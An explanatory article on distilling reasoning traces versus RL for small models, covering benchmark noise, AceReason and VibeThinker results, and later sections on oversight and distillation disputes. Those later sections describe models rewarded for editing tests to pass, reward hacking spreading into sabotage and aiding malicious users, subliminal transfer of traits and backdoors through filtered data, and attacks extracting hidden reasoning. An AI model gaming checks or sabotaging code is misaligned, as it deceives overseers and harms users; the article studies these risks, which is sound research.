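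RL wasn't always the best use of extra compute on a small model. OpenMath-Nemotron-7B, trained on far more mathematical traces and without RL, scored 74.8% on AIME 2024 and 61.2% on AIME 2025, well ahead of the first AceReason 7B. At 14B, AceReason scored higher. The later AceReason 7B, trained with better traces and RL, overtook OpenMath-Nemotron-7B on AIME 2025 but not on AIME 2024.

### How many traces before RL?

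For AceReason 1.1, Nvidia built seven sets of R1 traces, from 36,000 examples to 2.2 million, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on each. Scores rose with each larger set. Adding new problems helped more than adding answers to the same problems, though both raised scores. Scores also kept improving for about five passes over the data.

Nvidia then applied RL to students trained on two of these sets. The student trained on the larger set started 6.6 points ahead on AIME 2024, but RL cut its lead to 1.6 points. If this result held generally, RL would make up for most of the difference between a modest set of traces and a huge one.

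The two released 7B models tell a less uniform story. Better traces gave version 1.1 a head start over version 1.0, and the size of its lead changed with RL as follows:

| Lead of version 1.1 | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 6.5 | 3.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.4 | 11.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 11.2 | 5.4 |

On AIME 2025 the lead grew slightly, so the benefit of more traces doesn't always shrink. In both comparisons, the student that started ahead also finished ahead.

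The settings for RL can matter as much as the starting point. Liu and colleagues ran one phase of RL at three sampling temperatures. The student scored 67.6% on AIME 2024 with the middle temperature, and 64.6% and 65.3% with the other two. The best setting may differ between students, so comparing starting points under fixed settings can favour one of them by accident.

### What thirty questions can show

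In April 2025, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, questioned whether RL on distilled models worked at all. They tested published models again with the same software and hardware, and averaged ten runs. The ± figures give the standard deviation between runs:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| R1's 1.5B student | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
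| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

The last four models were made by training the first one further with RL. Hochlehnert and colleagues concluded that most such models had gained little or nothing, and that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly across tests. But even DeepScaleR's gain on AIME 2024 was 8.3 points, less than the 14.3 its developers reported.

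AIME has 30 problems a year, so each is worth 3.3 points. Luck enters a score through the sampled attempts and through the choice of problems. If N is the number of problems, n the number of attempts at each, and p the model's success rate on a problem, the variance of the score is

$$\text{Var}(\text{score}) = \frac{\overline{p\,(1-p)}}{nN} + \frac{\text{Var}(p)}{N}$$

where the bar means an average over problems. The first term is luck in the attempts. For R1's 1.5B student, the standard deviation from this source is 4.8 points with one run, 1.5 with ten and 0.6 with 64. The second term is luck in the choice of problems. With a single run, the two terms add up to the square of 8.3 points for a model that scores 28.7%. Subtracting the square of 4.8 leaves 6.7 points of uncertainty that no amount of repetition removes.

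Testing two models on the same problems cancels much of the uncertainty from the choice of problems, because a hard exam is hard for both. The remaining uncertainty depends on how much the improvement varies from problem to problem. If the gain on individual problems has a standard deviation of 25 points, the average gain over 30 problems has a standard error of 25/√30, or about 4.6 points. An 8-point improvement is then suggestive on one year's AIME and convincing if it holds across several competitions.

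Other test conditions add to the noise. When Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, AIME scores differed by up to 8 points. Changing the sampling temperature shifted some scores by up to 15 points. Chandak and colleagues checked seven popular papers on RL and found that most had significantly understated the starting model's score. In some, the trained model was worse than a correctly tested starting model.

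Checkpoint selection may explain part of DeepScaleR's lower score on retesting. A developer who tests many checkpoints on AIME and publishes the best one tends to pick one that scored well partly by luck. With 16 attempts per problem, the number Luo and colleagues used, the highest-scoring of 20 equally good checkpoints would typically score about three points above its true accuracy.

But the sceptical case is also overstated in places. Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that the improvements lie within the range of the starting model's own scores, but that range comes from single runs, which vary much more than an average of ten. On AIME 2024, the combined uncertainty in the averages for DeepScaleR and its starting model is about 2.6 points, so a gain of 8.3 points isn't just chance variation between runs. By the same calculation, FastCuRL's gain of 7.6 points is also real for these 30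 problems, although it shrinks to 4.7 on AIME 2025. Open-RS1 shows no gain on either test.

Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that SFT on traces produced large gains that held up on AIME 2025. OpenThinker2, one of the best 7B students they tested, scored 53.0% on AIME 2024, compared with 12.3% for the instruction-tuned Qwen model it started from. Comparing these gains with those from RL makes SFT look better than it should, because the RL models in the table started from a student that already had most of the gain from training on traces.

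Nvidia's results, published a month later, are much more reliable. Chen and colleagues made 64 attempts per problem, which reduces the error due to luck in the attempts to about 0.7 points. Their 7B model gained 13.5 points on AIME 2024, 14.6 on AIME 2025, 7.6 on HMMT and 11.0 on BRUMO, another university competition. The average gain over these roughly 120 problems is 11.7 points, about five times the uncertainty implied by the example above. All three AceReason models also gained more on AIME 2025 than on AIME 2024, so they don't show the overfitting that Hochlehnert and colleagues saw elsewhere.

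Nvidia doesn't seem to have understated its starting point either. It measured R1's 7B student at 39.0% on AIME 2025, the same average that Hochlehnert and colleagues got. But the scores after RL are still Nvidia's own measurements. The evidence supports a narrower conclusion than either side drew in early 2025, namely that long, carefully prepared RL runs improve distilled models considerably, but many small runs don't.

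### A high score can be a bad start

A developer who plans to use both methods has to decide which student to pass on to RL. Choosing the one with the highest score after SFT may not give the best model after RL. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training hundreds of models with SFT and then RL, using more than a million GPU-hours. In one set of experiments with an 8B Llama model, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after RL.

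Two ways of raising the SFT score were especially misleading. Training on the same traces for eight passes instead of two gave a better score but a visibly worse model after RL. Training on the shortest traces gave models an early lead, because a model quickly learns traces that resemble what it already writes, but these models then gained much less from RL than models trained on traces of mixed lengths.

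Some repetition helps. With the same SFT budget, two passes over half the examples usually beat one pass over all of them, both before and after RL. But the eight passes that Ren and colleagues found useful for SFT alone could be too many for a model that will later be trained with RL.

Kang and colleagues looked for better predictors. They varied either the amount of training on one dataset or the choice of data. The table shows how closely the ranking by each measure matched the final ranking after RL, where 1 is a perfect match.

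| Measure after SFT | Llama 8B, amount varied | Mistral 12B, amount varied | Llama 8B, data varied | Mistral 12B, data varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Loss on unseen traces | 0.94 | 0.90 | – | – |

A rising loss on held-out traces is a sign that the model is memorising its training traces. This measure works only when all the students are trained on the same kind of data, since otherwise the held-out traces would resemble some students' training data more than others'.

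Pass@64 predicts the results of RL well because RL turns occasional successes into frequent ones. A student that always solves 40% of the training problems and never solves the rest has a pass@1 and a pass@64 of 40%. Every group of its rollouts has identical rewards, so RL teaches it nothing. Another student that can solve 80% of the problems, each in only 30% of attempts, has a pass@1 of 24%. But 94% of its groups on those problems contain both successes and failures, so RL could bring its pass@1 close to 80%.

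Measurements by Hochlehnert and colleagues fit this difference between the two methods. Training a 7B Qwen model on R1's traces raised its AIME 2024 score by 5.7 points with one attempt and by 13.5 with ten. DeepScaleR's RL raised the one-attempt score by 9.0 points and the ten-attempt score by 0.2. The contrast was weaker on AIME 2025, and the two models differ in size and starting point, so the comparison is only an illustration.

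These findings seem to contradict Nvidia's, perhaps because the two groups changed different things. Nvidia's stronger students, which stayed ahead after RL, had seen more traces, while the failures Kang and colleagues describe came from repeating traces or choosing easy ones. Even in Kang and colleagues' experiments, a higher score after SFT usually meant a higher score after RL. The clearest exception was Qwen3-4B-Base, which did better after SFT but no better, and sometimes worse, after RL. Its pre-training may already have given it what the traces contained.

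### Several specialists, one model

Some laboratories now distil after RL instead of before it. They train several models or checkpoints with RL, each strong in one field, and distil them into a single model. DeepSeek built V3.2 and V4 this way, and Xiaomi's MiMo models and Z.ai's GLM-5 use related methods.

Separate RL runs avoid several of the difficulties Nvidia had. A mathematics run doesn't have to wait for slow programming tests, and each run can have its own length limit, temperature and selection of problems. Training on one field after another risks damaging earlier skills, whereas distillation can teach all the skills together. On-policy distillation does this with little compute, and specialists trained from the student's own starting model suit it because they behave much like the student.

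Xu, Liu and colleagues at Sina Weibo (2026), in *VibeThinker-3B*, describe a small model that combines nearly all of these ideas. They started from Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a base model for programming, and sampled several traces per problem from stronger teachers. They trained the model for five passes over the whole set, then two more over a hard subset. The subset left out traces shorter than 5,000 tokens and problems that an earlier 1.5B model solved more than a quarter of the time.

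During SFT, Xu and colleagues saved checkpoints and picked the best one for each field by pass@k instead of pass@1, in line with the advice from Kang and colleagues. They then merged these specialists by combining their parameters directly. RL followed on mathematics, programming and science in turn. Each problem had a weight that depended on the share p of the model's attempts that succeeded:

$$w = \exp\big(-\gamma\, D(p \,\|\, 0.5)\big)$$

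Here D measures the distance between p and one half, and γ is a positive constant. The weight is largest when half the attempts succeed, so training concentrates on problems the model can solve but not reliably.

Starting RL with a low token limit had worked for DeepScaleR and Nvidia, but here it taught the model to break off its reasoning early, and raising the limit later didn't fully undo this. Xu and colleagues suspect that the limit cut into good reasoning because their carefully filtered traces had left little useless text to trim. They allowed 64,000 tokens from the beginning instead. After this RL, they collected good solutions from each stage's checkpoints, trained the model on them to consolidate what it had learned, and finished with RL on following instructions.

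### Strong reasoning, fewer facts

VibeThinker-3B scored 94.3% on AIME 2026 and 80.2% on LiveCodeBench v6. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of 400 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, it scored 76.4%, close to the 78.3% of DeepSeek-V3.2, which has more than 200 times as many parameters. Chance affects the IMO-AnswerBench score much less than the AIME score because AIME has far fewer problems.

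These are the company's own figures, and its models trained on many rewritten versions of existing problems. Xu and colleagues removed training examples that shared runs of words with the tests, but this kind of filter can miss a reworded problem. Their best evidence that the scores don't depend on such overlap comes from LeetCode programming contests held between 25 April and 31 May 2026, shortly before the model's release, in which LeetCode accepted 96.1% of the model's solutions. The final scores don't show how much of the model's performance comes from its teachers and how much comes from RL.

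The model did less well on GPQA Diamond, with 70.2%, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that larger models know more. The gap was wider for their previous model, VibeThinker-1.5B. *Tiny Model, Big Logic* (2025) reports that it scored 46.7% on GPQA, 20 to 40 points behind the leading models of the time, although it did very well in mathematics. Xu and colleagues propose that a small network can hold reasoning procedures, such as searching, checking and correcting, because the same few procedures work on many problems. Facts don't compress this way, because knowing one rarely helps with another, so a model needs more parameters to store them.

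GPQA is an imperfect test of this idea because its questions require scientific reasoning as well as knowledge. Better reasoning, practice on science problems and a larger network could all have contributed to the rise of more than 23 points between the two VibeThinker models. SimpleQA measures factual recall more directly. R1-Zero scored 30.3% on it and R1 scored 30.1%, so two rounds of SFT and two of RL left DeepSeek's model with about the same factual recall as RL alone. This result agrees with the earlier experiments, in which imitation passed on skills much more easily than facts. It doesn't show how many parameters a model needs for reasoning or for recall. Measuring that would require training models of several sizes in the same way and testing the two abilities separately.

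## What does the choice mean for oversight and for copying a model's abilities?

A developer can read a teacher's traces and remove some before training a student on them. DeepSeek removed traces that mixed languages, and a developer could also remove traces in which the teacher cheats. One person could filter the thousand traces used in the s1 study by hand. DeepSeek's 600,000 reasoning examples would total about 3.7 billion tokens if all were as long as the mathematical ones, so programs or other models have to do most of the reading.

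An overseer can also read RL rollouts, but the model writes them during training, and what it writes changes as training goes on. A long training run produces millions of them. Unless somebody intervenes, the automatic check alone determines which rollouts are reinforced.

### Cheating that passes the check

Reward hacking is a particular danger in programming, where a model can sometimes edit the tests its code has to pass. Suppose one of eight rollouts rewrites the tests and passes, a second solves the problem honestly, and the other six make honest attempts but fail. GRPO gives each pass an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. The advantages of the seven honest rollouts sum to about −1.7, so the update makes cheating more likely and honest work, on balance, less likely. This pressure lasts as long as cheating passes more often than honest work, so it is strongest on hard problems.

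*Countdown-Code* (2026) found this pattern in a version of the number game in which the model could edit both its program and the test file. Models stopped solving the puzzles legitimately, though they could, and used exploits that took less effort. The study covers only one overt form of cheating and does not settle whether the cheating spreads beyond code.

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported a more serious consequence in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, for instance by training it on generated documents, and then ran RL on real programming tasks from Anthropic's own training. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to misbehave in ways that no task had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage code when it worked as a programming agent.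 Safety training on ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats but not in agentic tasks. One effective remedy was to tell the model during training that cheating was acceptable, which stopped the wider misbehaviour although the model still cheated.

Because the model had been told about the exploits, the study doesn't show how often a model would find them by itself. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* tried RL without documents describing the exploits. That model learned to cheat and sometimes found new exploits in unfamiliar tasks, but it didn't become misaligned more broadly. It's well established that RL rewards cheating when the check allows it, but whether the cheating spreads to other bad behaviour seems to depend on conditions that researchers haven't yet identified.

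Imitation can do similar damage. The same post describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which SFT on insecure code made models give malicious advice and say that humans should be enslaved. But a reviewer could have found the insecure code and removed it before training. A developer who filters traces only by their final answers loses this advantage, because traces in which the teacher cheated successfully also pass the filter.

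### Traits that a filter can't see

Reading the training data may not reveal what a student model will learn from it, as Cloud and colleagues showed in July 2025 in *Subliminal Learning*. In the set-up described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the experimenter tells a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats, for example, and has it continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student trained only on the numbers sometimes starts to favour cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with a teacher and student that shared a base model.

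A short calculation shows why a shared base helps. Let the student have parameters θ₀ and the teacher θ₀ + Δ, where Δ is a small change that gave the teacher its trait. On any input, the teacher's output differs from the student's by about JΔ, where J contains the derivatives of the output with respect to the parameters. If the student takes a step of size η to reduce the squared difference, its parameters move by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

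$$\Delta \cdot (\eta J^{\top} J \Delta) = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

This overlap is never negative, whatever the input, so learning to copy the teacher's numbers can also move the student towards the teacher's other habits. If the student had started from different parameters, its J would differ from the teacher's and the overlap could be positive or negative. The calculation covers only a single small step and doesn't give the size of the effect.

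Reasoning traces can also pass a teacher model's traits to its student. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) used several kinds of data, including worked solutions to primary-school mathematics problems, and removed responses that mentioned the teacher's trait. Students still picked up preferences, and those related to the teacher's preference often grew more than that preference itself. Testing a student only for its teacher's known traits could therefore miss the largest change.

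The effect extends beyond favourite animals. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3% to 59.8% after it trained on a skilled teacher's answers to unrelated requests. Another student learned a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. It switched to French after a female name, although a reviewer would have seen only number sequences in its training data.

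### Does the student need the teacher's base?

Two later studies cast doubt on whether subliminal learning requires the teacher and student to share a base model. If it did, it would matter mostly to laboratories that distil their own specialists into one model, and R1's Qwen and Llama students would be safe from it. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between small models that started from different random parameters and saw their pre-training data in a different order. It also found transfer in both directions between models of 160 million and 410 million parameters.

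In *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026), students with a different base model from the teacher's picked up traits about as strongly as students with the same base (average scores of 0.58 and 0.53). The researchers attribute this to how models relate tokens to one another in their final layer, which is similar even in models trained separately. When they removed the relevant part of that structure, transfer stopped for all four traits they tested. Traits can apparently transfer in more than one way, so the original effect may still depend on shared parameters.

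*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* reports that the effect disappears when training updates the whole model instead of only a small set of added parameters, as LoRA fine-tuning does. *Beyond Owls* and *Cross-Trait Transfer* both trained their student models with LoRA, so their results don't show whether the effect survives full fine-tuning. Large-scale distillation of reasoning usually updates every parameter, so if the finding holds up, the risk there is smaller than the early experiments suggested.

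Some apparent transfer is also just drift. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a model's preferences can shift even when its teacher had no preferences, so a fair test needs to include such a teacher for comparison. The study also greatly reduced transfer by using a KL penalty to keep the student close to its base model early in training, then relaxing the penalty. The student still kept much of what it was meant to learn.

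*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) looks for traits that nobody has thought to test for. It compares the changes that several datasets from one teacher make to a student. Averaging these changes tends to cancel what is specific to each dataset but preserve a hidden trait, because every dataset pushes the student in the same direction on that trait. The proof assumes that the trait is more consistent across datasets than any skill. That may not hold for reasoning traces, because the habit of reasoning at length is also present in all of them.

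A student model can change in unwanted ways even when the traces contain no hidden signal. Ren and colleagues found that training on long but ordinary mathematical traces made a model much more willing to comply with harmful requests. So a developer who has read and filtered every trace still has to test the student.

### How long does the advantage of exact traces last?

Competitors would like to train on the same reasoning traces that overseers can read. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, describes an internal study of how much the exact traces add to such training. Each run started from the same pretrained student and used a teacher's work on programming and defensive cybersecurity. The student saw the teacher's exact reasoning in some runs, and in others it saw the final answers, reasoning summaries and tool use that users see.

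After SFT, the students trained on exact traces usually did better on cybersecurity tests than the other students. OpenAI then trained both groups further with a little RL. After that, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos*, the students trained on exact traces led only at the largest amount of compute tested and trailed with less. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* explains that this compute was used for working on a task, not for training.

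So a competitor that can run RL may get back much of what it lost by not having the traces. The differences between Nvidia's student models on AIME 2024 shrank under RL, which is consistent with this. The advantage that remains may come from the habit of reasoning at length, which helps only if the model has enough tokens to finish.

OpenAI concludes that protecting traces can still limit the transfer of skills useful for cyberattacks. That is a reasonable reading, because a determined attacker would be willing to pay for the largest budget. But the result is OpenAI's own and supports a policy that benefits it commercially, and outsiders can't replicate it without the hidden traces. The result also covers only one field and a short RL run, and a longer run might erase the remaining lead or widen it.

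### Why laboratories hide their traces

OpenAI hid o1's traces in 2024 partly to protect its competitive position, but by 2026 its argument is mostly about safety. It argues that a student model can learn another model's skills without its refusals, and that even harmless answers about defending software may teach skills that help with attacks. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes the same case against distillation without permission, which it calls adversarial distillation. It accepts that developers have good reasons to distil their own models or license others to do so.

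Attackers can sometimes recover reasoning traces that a developer hides. In OpenAI's tests, automated attackers recovered reasoning from an earlier request in 54.0% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and in 0.2% of attempts against GPT-6.2 Astra.

Hiding reasoning traces also makes oversight harder for users. O’Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that users pay for these tokens and need them to notice when an autonomous process is going wrong. He grants that a chain of thought isn't always reliable, but says it often gives the first sign of trouble, and a user who can't see it may learn of a mistake only after the agent has acted. OpenAI can still read the traces, so customers have to depend on the company's monitoring.

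*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) tries a compromise in which the teacher model shows its reasoning traces but chooses tokens that make the traces poor training data. On two sets of mathematics problems, student models trained on these traces did significantly worse than those trained on ordinary traces, when the teacher's accuracy was the same. Users could still read the traces, but they would differ somewhat from what the model would otherwise have written.

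### The accusations against Chinese developers

OpenAI first alleged that DeepSeek had copied one of its models after R1 came out. The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models* reports that in February 2026 OpenAI repeated the charge in a memo to the US Congress, and Google complained of a campaign of more than 100,000 requests to its Gemini models. Anthropic gave the most detailed account at that stage, which Toner (2026) summarised in testimony to the US Senate. Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts for over 16 million exchanges that it judged to be attempts at distillation. Toner described this as a breach of Anthropic's terms of service, which makes it a contractual violation.

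The dispute grew in July 2026, when Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, said the US had information that Moonshot had developed K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model. The Chinese embassy in Washington called the allegations "entirely unfounded", according to Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5*. Moonshot denied that K3 came from distillation. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, thought it too soon to judge if Moonshot had used his company's models for this purpose. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and that some stressed K3's technical innovations.

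Some evidence followed in August, when researchers at the University of Tübingen and other institutions gave open models the first few words of hidden traces from American models. K3 in particular continued them in a similar way. A DeepSeek model and one from Thinking Machines Lab showed no such resemblance to Anthropic's Claude Opus, so not all reasoning models share it. But the researchers said their work "cannot causally establish distillation", as The Indian Express' *Can an AI model’s ‘reasoning’ be extracted?* notes. K3 could have picked up the style from training data that somebody else had collected.

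In September, OpenAI and Anthropic both accused Moonshot directly. OpenAI had found 16,000 attempts to extract hidden reasoning on 24 and 25 July. It attributed a core part of the wider campaign to people associated with Moonshot, but wasn't sure whether a single actor was behind all of it. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* adds that the attempts were "not necessarily successful". Anthropic said Moonshot had obtained full reasoning traces from Claude.

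These reports are better evidence that people tried to collect training data than that a particular model learned from it. The peak in OpenAI's account came after K3's release, so it can't explain K3's abilities. The amounts are large enough to matter, since sixteen million exchanges is 20 times the number of examples DeepSeek used to train its distilled students. But without access to a developer's training data, outsiders can't tell how much of a model's performance came from such material and how much came from the developer's own RL.

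### Ordinary practice, or theft?

Much of the disagreement is about permission to distil, since nearly every developer does it. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, points out that OpenAI sells customers tools for distillation. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* calls distillation a standard industry technique and its use on closed models a long-standing grey area. It gives American examples: Nvidia's latest Nemotron models learned largely from Chinese open models, the research institute Ai2 built its Olmo models with data from open and closed models, and Elon Musk's company xAI distilled from OpenAI. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, has defended the practice as important to open-source AI and warned that restricting it would put the US at a disadvantage.

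These examples weaken the claim that distillation is theft in itself, but they don't excuse a company that breaks terms it agreed to or uses false accounts. Learning from a model whose developer released the weights for others to use also differs from extracting reasoning that a developer chose to hide.

Better technical defences may not end distillation. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that making it more expensive or less effective is unlikely to remove the incentive, and that governments may need broader policies. Imitation takes so much less compute than RL that it can remain the cheaper way to train a small model even if traces become many times harder to get.
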